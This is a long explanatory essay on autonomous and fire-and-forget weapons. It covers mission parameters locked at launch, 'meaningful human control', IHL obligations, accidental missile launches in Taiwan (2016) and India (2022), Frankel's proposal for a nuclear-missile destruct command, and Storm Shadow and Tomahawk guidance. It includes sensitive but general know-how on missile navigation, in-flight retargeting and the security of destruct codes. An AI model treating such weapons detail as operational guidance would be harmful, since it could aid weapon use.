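# Mission parameters fixed at launch in autonomous weapons, and meaningful human control

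## What is fixed before launch, what can change afterwards, and who can change it

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a human has activated it. Sea mines have worked this way for more than a century, and so do some of the guns that defend warships against missiles. With many other guided weapons, humans pick the target and the weapon only finds its way there. All of these weapons have mission parameters, the settings that define the weapon's task: the target or type of target, the route, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the conditions for not striking.

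Weapons differ in how much those settings can change after launch. Some carry out a mission that nobody can alter. Others have a data link (a radio, satellite or fibre connection) through which an operator can send a new target or call off the strike, and a few can change targets on their own. Lawyers, diplomats and engineers disagree about which of these arrangements leave humans sufficiently in charge. Since 2013, much of that debate has used the term "meaningful human control".

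### One strike, from planning to impact

On the night of 20 March 2011, early in the air campaign over Libya, Britain planned two attacks on the Libyan military's command systems. A submarine in the Mediterranean fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, which hit their targets. Tornado GR4 bombers then left RAF Marham in England, on a round trip of about 3,000 miles, to attack other targets with Storm Shadow cruise missiles.

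Planners had fixed most of the Tornados' mission before take-off. The Storm Shadow missile is for pre-planned attacks on fixed or stationary targets such as hardened bunkers, according to the data sheet *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2019). BiP Solutions, a British publisher, describes a planning system that loads the target details into the missile's main computer before the aircraft leaves. Until then, the planners can change anything, including the target building, the approach and the night of the attack.

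Once the aircraft are in the air, the only choices left are whether and when to fire. On 20 March, that was enough for commanders to call off an attack after learning that civilians were in the area, and the Tornado crews flew home with all their missiles. *Coalition operations in Libya to continue* (2011) records a briefing in which Major General John Lorimer, the military's spokesman, told reporters that the news came in after the Tornados had taken off. A second government notice, *Updated* (2011), says more specifically that it arrived as the aircraft moved into the area.

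Eight days later, Tornados from the same base did fire Storm Shadows, at ammunition bunkers near Sabha in the southern desert. After release, the missile spreads its wings, descends to fly close to the ground, and steers by inertial navigation, GPS and the shape of the terrain. Near the end, an infrared seeker compares the target building with a stored picture, but this comparison does not take account of people who have walked up to the building since launch. Janes' *Typhoon fires Storm Shadow operationally for first time* gives a range of more than 250 kilometres, which takes a missile flying below the speed of sound at least twelve minutes to cover. The Storm Shadow of 2011 was a fire-and-forget weapon, one that needs no guidance from the operator after launch, and nobody could redirect it or call it back during the flight. Before the Typhoon strike that Janes reports, the British had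 checked the area for civilians, and with this missile such a check can help only before launch.

### Two locks, and a third variable

A mission can be "locked" in two senses. It is locked against the operator when no human can change or stop it after launch, and locked against the machine when the weapon's own software cannot change it without a human. A weapon can have both locks, either one or neither. A related term in AI safety is corrigibility, which describes a system that lets its operators stop, correct or redirect it and does not resist.

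| | Software cannot change the mission | Software can change the mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cannot change it after launch** | Storm Shadow, as Britain used it in 2011 | Golden Horde trial bomb with no link to the ground |
| **Humans can change it after launch** | Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile | Golden Horde trial bomb with a link to a ground station |

The Block IV Tomahawk can take a new target over a satellite link, but it does not choose one for itself. Golden Horde was a United States Air Force trial programme in which small bombs shared data by radio and could swap targets under rules that humans had loaded before release. The same bomb appears in both rows because the lock against the operator depends on whether the weapon has a working link. If an enemy jams the radio, a weapon can move from the bottom row to the top in mid-flight. The lock against the machine is also a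 matter of degree. A Golden Horde bomb could change its target but not the rules for changing it, so each parameter has to be considered separately.

The table does not show whether the people launching a weapon have chosen a specific target or only a target class, which is at least as important. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking what it finds), searches for active air-defence radars. The operator cannot redirect it and its software cannot switch it to another kind of target, so it belongs in the same cell as Storm Shadow. But the people who launch a Storm Shadow have chosen a specific target, such as a particular bunker, while those who launch a Harpy have chosen only a target class and do not know which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one.

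*Target profiles* (2019), written by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, distinguishes two kinds of weapon. One applies force to a "where and when" that a human has stipulated, and the other applies force to a "what". The second kind needs a target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. For an anti-personnel mine the profile might be any weight above 10 kilograms, and for an anti-vehicle mine any weight above 150 kilograms. Other profiles use the heat of an engine, the sound of a ship or the signal of a radar.

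A profile only approximates what its designers had in mind. The mine with the 10-kilogram spring is meant for enemy soldiers, but other people, animals and vehicles will also set it off. Moyes gives a more worrying example, a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers try it only on armoured vehicles and tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, the commander will not know that a civilian lorry also fits the profile. Moyes suggests, among other rules, a ban on profiles that can change while the weapon is in use. In the table's terms, the law would then require this one parameter to be locked against the machine.

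The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has called on states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons, uses the same distinction to define them. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings trigger its strikes on the basis of a generalised target profile. Locking on to a pre-defined target does not count. The definition depends on who picks the individual target, not on who can revise that choice, which depends on what is locked at launch. A Storm Shadow therefore falls outside the category even if nobody can stop it, while a ship's defensive gun falls inside it even though an operator can switch it off at any moment.

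A specific target can also be the wrong one. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) describes a United States missile strike on an elementary school in Iran that killed at least 175 people, and traces it to a "targeting error". If the target data are wrong, a missile that follows them exactly will hit the wrong target. A link to the missile would help only if somebody noticed the mistake in time.

### How a strike can stop after launch

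A human abort, in which a person orders the weapon to break off, is the most flexible way to stop an attack after launch, but it has the most demanding requirements. At a minimum, the link must carry a command that the right missile receives, accepts as genuine and carries out before impact. The operator also needs a reason to abort and must know roughly where the missile is, since an order that arrives too late is useless. In Libya, the reason came from information unrelated to the missiles themselves, and a link that carried one short command would have been enough. Where the weapon's own camera provides the only view of the target, the link must also send back pictures quickly enough for a person to look and respond. To avoid causing harm after the abort, the weapon needs an empty place to crash, fuel to fly on, or a way to destroy itself.

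The ICRC finds that operators who can intervene already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that militaries use most of these weapons where there are no civilians. Mines are the main exception. However, a supervisor is of little use if the weapon selects and strikes targets faster than a person can react.

The second way is a preset abort condition, a rule loaded before launch that makes the weapon cancel its own strike. Article 36 describes the general form as a target profile with an exception: strike x unless y is close by. The usual example is a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance. Moyes gives several reasons to doubt that such conditions are purely beneficial. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but the weapon would spare only those that match a stored pattern, and many vehicles used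 as ambulances would not match. The extra profile also makes the weapon harder to predict. The most serious problem is that commanders may feel able to use the weapon in places they know too little about, on the assumption that the software will deal with any problems. Moyes is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that ceases fire when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because an aircraft can appear in only a few ways. For the harder cases, Moyes proposes fitting the condition if it works but leaving it out of the calculation when judging how many civilians an attack may harm, which seems right.

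The third way is for the weapon to destroy or disable itself after a set time. This limits how long the launch decision has to remain valid, but a timer does not respond to events at the target, so it cannot protect civilians who arrive before it runs out. In 1907, states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their user has lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions only if each submunition has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The ICRC wants a comparable rule for autonomous weapons. Those that a user cannot deactivate would need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup.

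### The law that a launch decision has to satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that come up again and again with these weapons.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship meets that test by its nature, while a hotel meets it only while troops are using it.

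Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is based on what the attacker could reasonably foresee before the attack, so the outcome alone neither proves nor excuses a breach.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would break either of the other rules.

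These rules concern the situation in which the weapon strikes, but with a locked weapon the last human judgement comes earlier, at activation, after which the weapon can strike with no further human input. For a Storm Shadow, activation is the moment of release. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, though it acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack and when one starts. On its reading, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That may be manageable when the target class is enemy radars or warships, but it is much harder with trucks, because soldiers and fleeing families may drive the same model.

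The ICRC also infers from the rule on precautions that an attacker may have to use a different weapon if one is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians by letting a human intervene before impact. An inability to intervene is then partly a result of the attacker's choice of weapon.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a response to British military doctrine. In a 2011 note, the Ministry of Defence described a hypothetical drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry said it would be "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data, and that this would be entirely legal provided the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 thought this naive about the law. It argued that nobody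 can compute where civilian harm becomes excessive, and that the rule requires a moral judgement by a human who is free to get it wrong.

The paper also argues that a human setting some mission parameters cannot be sufficient control, because nobody has in mind a fully autonomous weapon for which no human sets any. The British government continued to rely on much the same fact. In the June 2013 House of Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister reassured members that although a few defensive systems could operate automatically, a person was always involved in setting the parameters of the automatic mode. This was no doubt an accurate description, but a person is also involved in setting the parameters of a minefield.

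Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the objectives and the likely effects. A human must start the attack with a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may cover several objects, but control is no longer meaningful once a weapon moves from one attack to the next without the separate, timely assessment of the circumstances that each attack needed.

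Much of this depends on the word "adequate", and the phrase soon spread without that qualifier. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using the phrase for control over the weapon system, over its critical functions or over individual attacks. An operator can easily have one kind of control without another. For example, an operator may control a loitering munition in the sense of being able to switch it off at any time, yet know almost nothing about what it is diving at. Negotiators in Geneva later used different wording. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* comments on a UN draft that referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and would have limited the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

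*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), is the fullest attempt to define "meaningful human control". It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends "the process" to include machines and arrives at two necessary conditions for such control.

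The first condition is tracking: the whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The explanation uses conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If children were at the target, the system would register them; if there were none, it would not register any; and its actions would vary accordingly. Being right in the actual case is not enough. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

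The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The model is the drunk driver, who was in no state to drive well at the time of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier, sober decision to drink. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is somebody else's business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, nobody meets the condition, which leaves what the literature calls a responsibility gap.

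Before launch, tracking requires the parameters to reflect the reasons for the attack. The stored picture must show the right building, and the hour must be one when few people are about. After launch, tracking depends on whether the strike would change if a relevant fact did. On 20 March 2011, the strike would have changed in response to such a fact while the missiles were still attached to the Tornados. Had they been released, it would not have changed for the next twelve minutes or more.

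A fire-and-forget missile is not necessarily outside meaningful human control. An artillery shell responds to nothing after it leaves the barrel, yet hardly anyone thinks that gunners lack control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for this, since they accept that one may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability, though they do not say where. Fixing the parameters at launch seems to weaken control only to the extent that the facts behind the decision are likely to change before impact. That likelihood depends on the length of the flight, the size of the area and the kind of target. It is low for a flight of a few minutes to a bunker in the desert, but would be very high for a flight of several hours over a town.

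Tracing mainly concerns what people do before launch. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that a commander who has followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, keeps sufficient control even if no operator takes part in the engagement itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require being near in time or space, but they doubt that commanders can know all they would need to know, even if ordered to take it into account. They cite a list by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon: the weapon's range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for extra supervision, whether staff could shut it down at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

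A link adds another person to the chain after launch, and that person needs the same understanding. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is not in control. An abort button could weaken tracing if the commander launches more freely because an operator is watching, while the operator assumes the commander has already checked. Under the theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and gets the intended result, has meaningful human control over it. This control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for the attack, but it does not make the attack lawful.

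The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use, and it must review the legality of new weapons before it adopts them. Commanders answer for the decision to attack and for the choice of weapon and parameters. Operators answer for what they could see and still do, which with a fire-and-forget missile covers only the time up to release. Designers can be at fault if a weapon's real target profile is wider than the one they described to its users, but criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention, and designers are far removed from any particular attack. If the Tornado crews had fired on 20 March a few minutes before the warning came in, they might have done nothing wrong given what they knew, and any inquiry would have had to begin with whoever last checked the area for civilians.

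## Accidental missile launches and the debate over a destruct command

The crew of a Taiwanese warship launched a missile by accident in 2016, and an Indian missile unit did the same in 2022. Investigators then had to work out which earlier acts had made the launches possible. Nobody stopped either missile in flight, although engineers have long known how to make that possible. A missile on a test flight usually carries a receiver and an explosive charge so that a safety officer can destroy it if it strays. The United States left that equipment out of its nuclear missiles, and the reasons its generals gave apply in part to other weapons too.

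### A fishing boat off Penghu, July 2016

On the morning of 1 July 2016, the *Chin Chiang*, a 500-ton Taiwanese patrol ship, was docked at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung, waiting for examiners to test its combat readiness. It carried Hsiung Feng III missiles, supersonic anti-ship weapons that fly low over the water. The fullest account of what followed comes from the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, in its motion to impeach nine naval personnel (*彈劾案文*).

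Soon after six, two sailors fitted test sets in two of the ship's four missile positions. A test set lets a crew practice the whole launch procedure without firing anything. The other two positions held live missiles, which could launch only with their connectors attached. Under a safety notice at the console, crews were to leave the connectors off during tests unless they were certain they meant to fire. Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu, who ran fire control, believed the examiners wanted to see the whole system ready. He sent a sailor for four connectors, though two would have been enough, and the weapons officer, Lieutenant Hsu Po-wei, handed them over. When the console's display began to malfunction, Chen ordered the connectors removed, and the sailor left them in the radar room. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found them there and plugged all four back in.

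The captain left for a meeting at 7:55. Ten minutes later the crew had a borrowed display panel working. Chen set the console to combat mode to test the circuits, told Kao to enter two imaginary targets, and left to report the repair. While Chen was away for five to seven minutes, Kao, who had slept for about four hours, practised the launch procedure alone. According to the Control Yuan's investigation report (*調查報告*), Kao chose a mode in which several missiles arrive at the target together, and the software picked missiles 1 and 3. Position 1 held a test set, but missile 3 was live, as the screen showed, and it launched at 8:15.

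In an early report, Defense News (2016) cited an anonymous ministry official who said a sailor had switched the console from simulation to combat mode. According to the Control Yuan, the console was already in combat mode. The console also stays in its last mode after a restart, so it can be in combat mode without the crew having selected it that morning.

The missile's programmed target was a nonexistent ship about 74 kilometres north-west of the base. It covered the distance in about two minutes, at more than 600 metres a second. Near the Penghu islands it "automatically searched for a target", as Taipei Times' *Three jailed for deadly missile blunder* (2017) puts it, and found the *Hsiang Li Sheng*, a Taiwanese fishing boat. Pan's *Judicial probe into missile launch continues* (2016) reports that prosecutors found the missile had entered near the bow and left through the stern without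 exploding. The missile killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured his son and two crew members from Vietnam and the Philippines.

Kao had entered a location, and the missile's seeker selected the target. A small carbon-fibre fishing boat fitted the seeker's target profile, whatever that was. The official cited by Defense News was impressed that the missile had hit something so hard to detect, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it malfunctioned. Kao's key presses activated the weapon, but because Kao was only practising, nobody had asked the questions that should come first, such as what other vessels were in the area.

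Kao pressed "cancel" on the screen as soon as the missile launched, but it flew on. Chen heard the launch, had the connectors pulled off, ran back and restarted the console in training mode. Reporters asked why the crew had not used the missile's self-destruct system. According to Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016), the defence ministry answered that the navy installs it only for formal military exercises. The *Chin Chiang* was undergoing a "test of training results", which did not count as one.

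Even with the device installed, the navy would have had very little time to use it. The captain and a squadron commander telephoned their superiors at 8:16. The navy set up a crisis centre at 8:17, about when the missile reached the boat, and its commander arrived in the operations room at 8:18. Only Kao, who was alone at the console, could have acted in time.

### An Indian missile in Pakistan, March 2022

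The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia developed together. On 9 March 2022, one flew about 200 kilometres from Sirsa in northern India and crashed near Mian Channu in Pakistan, according to Kadidal and Gairola's *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. BW Businessworld puts the crash about 124 kilometres beyond the border. The crash hurt nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, calls the missile unarmed, while the Indian Air Force has called it a "combat missile" in court. Both descriptions can be right if it was an operational missile without its warhead.

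India's explanation changed over two years. On 11 March the defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). In August the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). The air force explained how the launch happened only in March 2024, when it had to reply to a Delhi High Court case in which one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal.

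The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* quotes that reply as saying that the missile's combat connectors "remained connected to the junction box". A road convoy was about to move as part of an inspection, and its commander had not made sure that the crews disconnected every missile on the mobile launcher. But a connector left in place does not launch a missile by itself. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, quotes a further passage, which says that the combat crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". So by the air force's own account, a person's action launched the missile, but it remains unclear what that action was.

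In both accidents, an inspection was due and a crew had left a part connected that should have been disconnected. Much less is public about the Indian missile's flight. It is not publicly known what target the BrahMos had in its memory or whether the unit had any way to destroy the missile. A missile that fast covers 200 kilometres in well under ten minutes, so any decision to destroy it would have had to be quick.

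Pakistani radar cannot distinguish an accidental launch from an attack. In March 2023 the Indian government told the court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports. The government gave this as a reason to uphold Sharma's dismissal.

### Who answered for the launches

Taiwan's navy punished seven officers on the day of the accident, including its commander, according to Focus Taiwan. The next day the defence minister went to the Huang family's home to apologise, according to Central News Agency's *Minister apologizes to victim's family for missile blunder* (2016). The state later paid the family more than NT$30 million (close to a million US dollars). In September 2017 the Kaohsiung District Court convicted three men of causing death by negligence and sentenced Chen to two years,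 Kao to 18 months and Hsu to 14 months. The judge explained that Chen had admitted nothing and had been more negligent than the man who pressed the button. In June 2018 the High Court upheld two of the sentences on appeal and reduced the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018).

All three had broken rules they could have known, and the court found that Chen knew two of the missiles had no test sets. The case fits the drunk-driver model from the previous section. Nobody was in a position to judge anything at 8:15, but several people had been earlier that morning, so there was no responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense.

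Three convictions may not have been an adequate response, because the Control Yuan, after interviewing dozens of people, concluded that the accident was not an isolated case and that the navy's internal controls had failed as a whole. Ships of this class had carried the missile for nearly six years without a drill manual for it, and the navy issued one within four weeks of the accident. The examiners' scoring sheet had once specified test sets and training mode, but later versions were vague enough for a crew to think that the test called for live missiles. One weapons officer told investigators that ships had always done it that way and had always passed. The *Chin Chiang* should not have been scheduled for examination, because her captain had held command for less than three months. A staff officer had removed her from the list for that reason, but a clerical error put her back.

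According to the Control Yuan's figures, ten of the twelve ships in the class correctly drew two connectors for their examinations, while the *Chin Chiang* and one sister ship drew four or five. The instructions were poor, but most crews followed them, so it does not seem unfair to hold the *Chin Chiang*'s crew responsible.

Holding only the crew responsible would have been unfair, because a new crew with the same habits could have done the same thing a year later. The Control Yuan went further, moving to impeach officers from the captain up to the rear admiral in charge of the flotilla, along with the examiners who had failed to notice live missiles in earlier tests. Its separate *糾正案文* formally censured the defence ministry. Chen Wei-han's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that the navy promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches, which comes close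 to an admission that the equipment had contributed.

India's handling is harder to assess. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that the air force's court of inquiry heard 16 witnesses and held three members of the combat team responsible. Sharma says the air force blamed him unfairly. The convoy commander, the crew and the launcher's commander each had a different part in the accident, and the public has seen only the extracts that one side chose to submit to a court. In *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, Ul Hassan (2024) doubts the Indian account altogether. An inquiry by a body outside the air force would have answered that suspicion better than a third version of events.

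In both countries, the charges and dismissals concerned what people did before launch. This made legal sense because the breaches occurred then, but it also meant that nobody had to answer for the decision to field a missile that could not be stopped after launch.

### Frankel's case for a destruct command

Nobody can recall a nuclear ballistic missile after launch, and that was a deliberate choice. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most detailed argument for adding a destruct command in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). Richard Garwin had discussed such a system in 1979, but Frankel worked out how one might be built and defended.

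Frankel's starting point was that a range safety officer could destroy a test missile or a space shuttle's boosters in flight, but nuclear-armed missiles had no such equipment. In the 1971 Accidents Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to "immediately make every effort" to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authorisation. Without a destruct command, neither could do much to keep that promise. Frankel searched the archives of the US Air Force and its contractors, and asked former officials including Robert McNamara, but found no official study of the idea.

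Before launch, the United States relied on permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. But in 1990 the navy's weapons still lacked them and relied on human procedures alone. Frankel proposed a counterpart that would work after launch, a "destructive action link".

Using such a link involves five steps. Sensors must detect the launch, as infrared satellites already did for ballistic missiles. The news must reach a control centre. Someone there must decide whether the launch was unauthorised, and Frankel held that only those with the authority to launch could make that decision. A coded signal must then reach the missile, and the target country must learn what is happening.

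The radio link would be easy to provide. Frankel assumed 50 different codes of 32 bits each, sent six times over ten minutes, with the transmitter silent for nine-tenths of that time. That is 9,600 bits in 60 seconds of transmission, or 160 bits a second. At such a low rate, the receiver picks up little noise. A transmitter on a satellite orbiting 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth would need only about 12 watts, even for a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise. Most of the cost would come from the satellites and from altering the warheads.

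Destroying the missile in a way that convinces the other side is more difficult. The simplest signal would disarm the warhead, but the country under the flight path could not see that this had happened and might retaliate. Blowing up the missile soon after launch, before it appears on the other side's radar, would avoid that problem, but the rocket could easily burn out before anyone had detected the launch, assessed it and decided whether to destroy the missile. Frankel therefore preferred to destroy it in the middle of its flight, high above the atmosphere. A conventional explosion there could be faked, but a very small nuclear one would give off X-rays that the other side's satellites could check. For cruise missiles, Frankel suggested a command to disarm, turn towards empty ocean and climb to where radar could track them.

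### What codes can protect against

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American land-based missiles, had already refused a destruct command. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says SAC objected that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in mid-flight. It also quotes Power, presumably the SAC general Thomas Power, who warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. On this view, a stop command gives the enemy a new and particularly good point of attack, since one stolen secret could disarm a whole force.

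An enemy might obtain the destruct command in several ways, of which guessing is the least promising. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the missile accepts only 100 attempts, the chance of guessing the code is about 1 in 43 million.

Eavesdropping does not work much better, because each code is a random number and an enemy who intercepts one learns nothing about the next. Frankel would change the codes regularly, generating each new one at the missile and combining it bit by bit with a second random number held only by the missile field and the control centre. An eavesdropper on the line would hear only the result, which is also a random number. If every missile has its own code, a recording of a genuine destruct signal is useless too, because the missile it was for is already gone.

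Encryption does not protect the codes if a spy copies them where they are stored. Frankel proposed keeping the codes at separate sites and splitting each one so that a thief would need pieces from several places. This would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

Frankel answered Bundy by proposing a second secret number, the "disable code". The control centre would send it after an irrevocable decision to launch, and the missile would then no longer accept a destruct command, so an enemy could not use stolen destruct codes. This deals with the case that worried SAC most, a deliberate retaliation after an attack. However, the protection depends on the second signal getting through. If the disable code fails to arrive, an enemy could still destroy the missile with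 a stolen code.

Disabling the destruct command right after launch does not work for a launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles because its sensors indicate an incoming attack. Frankel argued that a destruct command would change the debate over that policy because it would give leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. But they would have to leave the command switched on for those 20 minutes, which is when an enemy would use a stolen destruct code if the attack were real. Frankel accepted that in this case the disable code, and the reassurance it gives the president, would have to wait.

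Jamming is a smaller problem for a missile's destruct link than for a drone's control link, which the operator may need to complete the attack. If jamming blocks the destruct command, the missile keeps flying, as it would have without a receiver.

Codes do not address the objections about how people would behave. One is that deterrence could weaken, because an adversary has less to fear from missiles it believes, rightly or wrongly, it could destroy in flight. A launch that cannot be undone also has some deterrent value of its own, because threats can no longer stop it. If the launching side can still destroy its missiles, the other side has up to half an hour to coerce it into doing so. Frankel pointed out that revocability can also strengthen deterrence. An enemy may doubt that any leader would launch on a radar warning when the act is final, and may doubt it less when the leader can take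 the missiles back. Which effect is larger depends on what adversaries believe, and there is no experience to settle it.

The other behavioural objection is that people would rely on the option. A crew might take less care before launch, and a president might launch early or use missiles in flight to "play chicken". Frankel replied that this was hardly realistic given 40 years of nuclear history. That is weak evidence, because no leader in those years had missiles that could be destroyed after launch. The reply also leaves out the other side, which would see warheads coming on its radar and would have to trust a telephone call saying that they would blow up in time. Article 36 had a similar worry about ambulance detectors, that a safeguard can lead to more deaths than it prevents if it makes people readier to launch.

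Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they objected to a destruct command because added parts make a missile more complicated and less reliable. They disliked locks before launch even more, because a lock takes a decision away from the commander, while a destruct command reverses it afterwards.

### Official policy since 1990

No later American government appears to have published a position on the destruct command. Officials turned to safeguards that apply before launch. War on the Rocks reports that the locks now cover submarine-launched missiles as well as those in silos, which removes one of the gaps Frankel complained about. Presidents and candidates expressed concern about accidental launches, but the remedy they discussed was keeping missiles at a lower level of alert. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that having so many weapons on high alert might create an unacceptable risk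 of accidental or unauthorized launch, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

In *The Author Responds*, a reply to a critic who had listed the protections against unauthorised use, von Hippel (2024) points out that locks don't prevent a launch the president authorises by mistake. He writes that the launch-on-warning posture leaves a president less than ten minutes to decide, probably with Strategic Command pressing for a launch if it believes the warning. A destruct command is one of the few devices that could still undo a mistaken launch. However, it would also give those pressing for a launch the new argument that the president could always reverse it.

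### The same command on a conventional missile

Most of SAC's objections are weaker for the Hsiung Feng III. It is not part of a nuclear deterrent, and if each missile had its own code, a stolen code would compromise only one missile. Some modern cruise missiles, including the Block IV Tomahawk, already accept commands in flight, so at least one navy has accepted the risk of a stolen or imitated signal. Taiwan's exercise missiles show that the destruct equipment fits.

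A destruct command might even have worked on 1 July 2016. Kao pressed "cancel" straight after the launch, and if that button had sent a destruct signal, it would have needed neither a satellite nor a superior's decision. The signal would have had to be sent quickly, because a sea-skimming missile soon drops below the horizon of the ship that fired it. After perhaps a minute, a direct radio command from the pier could no longer have reached the missile.

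## Cruise missiles: from fixed targets to redirection in flight

Storm Shadow and Tomahawk both fly low and below the speed of sound, carry warheads of around 450 kilograms and hit buildings hundreds of kilometres away. As with Storm Shadow, nobody could alter an early Tomahawk's mission after launch. That changed in 2004, when the US Navy started to field Block IV, which has a satellite link. A strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 is a hard test of how useful such a link is.

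### How Storm Shadow finds one building

A missile that flies a stored route must track its position. Its inertial system calculates position from the accelerations measured since release, so small measurement errors accumulate. A good system may be off by about a kilometre after an hour. Over a fifteen-minute Storm Shadow flight, the error might be 200 or 300 metres, enough to put the warhead in the wrong street. GPS removes most of that error, but an enemy can jam it.

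Terrain matching needs no outside signal. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and other instruments measure its height above sea level. If the missile is 200 metres above the sea and 80 metres above the ground, the ground below it is 120 metres high. Repeated readings produce a profile of the terrain along the missile's track. For each position where the missile might be, the computer calculates the average difference between the measured ground heights and those on a stored elevation map. The position with the smallest difference is the best estimate. The method fails over open water or flat desert because every position fits about equally well.

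Close to the target, the missile climbs, drops its nose cover and dives, which gives the infrared camera a clear view and the warhead a steep angle for breaking through concrete. The software compares shapes in the camera image with those in the stored picture, and repeats the comparison to correct the aim as the building grows larger in the frame.

Sometimes the missile cannot match what it detects to the building in its target file, perhaps because of smoke or because it is in the wrong place. Planners can load a crash point, a place where a falling missile should do little harm, and the missile flies there instead. This preset abort condition is unusually simple because the missile only has to register that it cannot recognise the building, not identify an ambulance or a crowd. Because it checks only for a match, the rule can stop the missile from hitting a building other than the one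 in the file, but not from hitting a hospital that the file wrongly labels "barracks".

### What the Tomahawk's link allows

The Tomahawks the navy fired in the 1991 Gulf War also matched the terrain along the way to stored maps and the ground near the target to stored pictures. Preparing a new mission could take days because planners ashore needed maps and images for the whole route. GPS shortened that work in the 1990s. Block IV then added the link and a camera that can send back a picture.

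To allow for redirection, planners can load a Block IV missile with up to 15 alternate targets before launch, in addition to its main target. In flight, the missile transmits its position and condition by satellite. A controller, aboard a ship or at a headquarters ashore, picks a missile with enough fuel to reach an alternate target and sends it a coded message selecting that target. The missile then leaves its original route and flies the new one.

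The controller can also send coordinates that nobody loaded beforehand. The missile then relies mainly on GPS and its inertial system, presumably without the images planners would have prepared for a planned target. It will go to whatever position the message contains, so a mistyped digit could send it to the wrong place.

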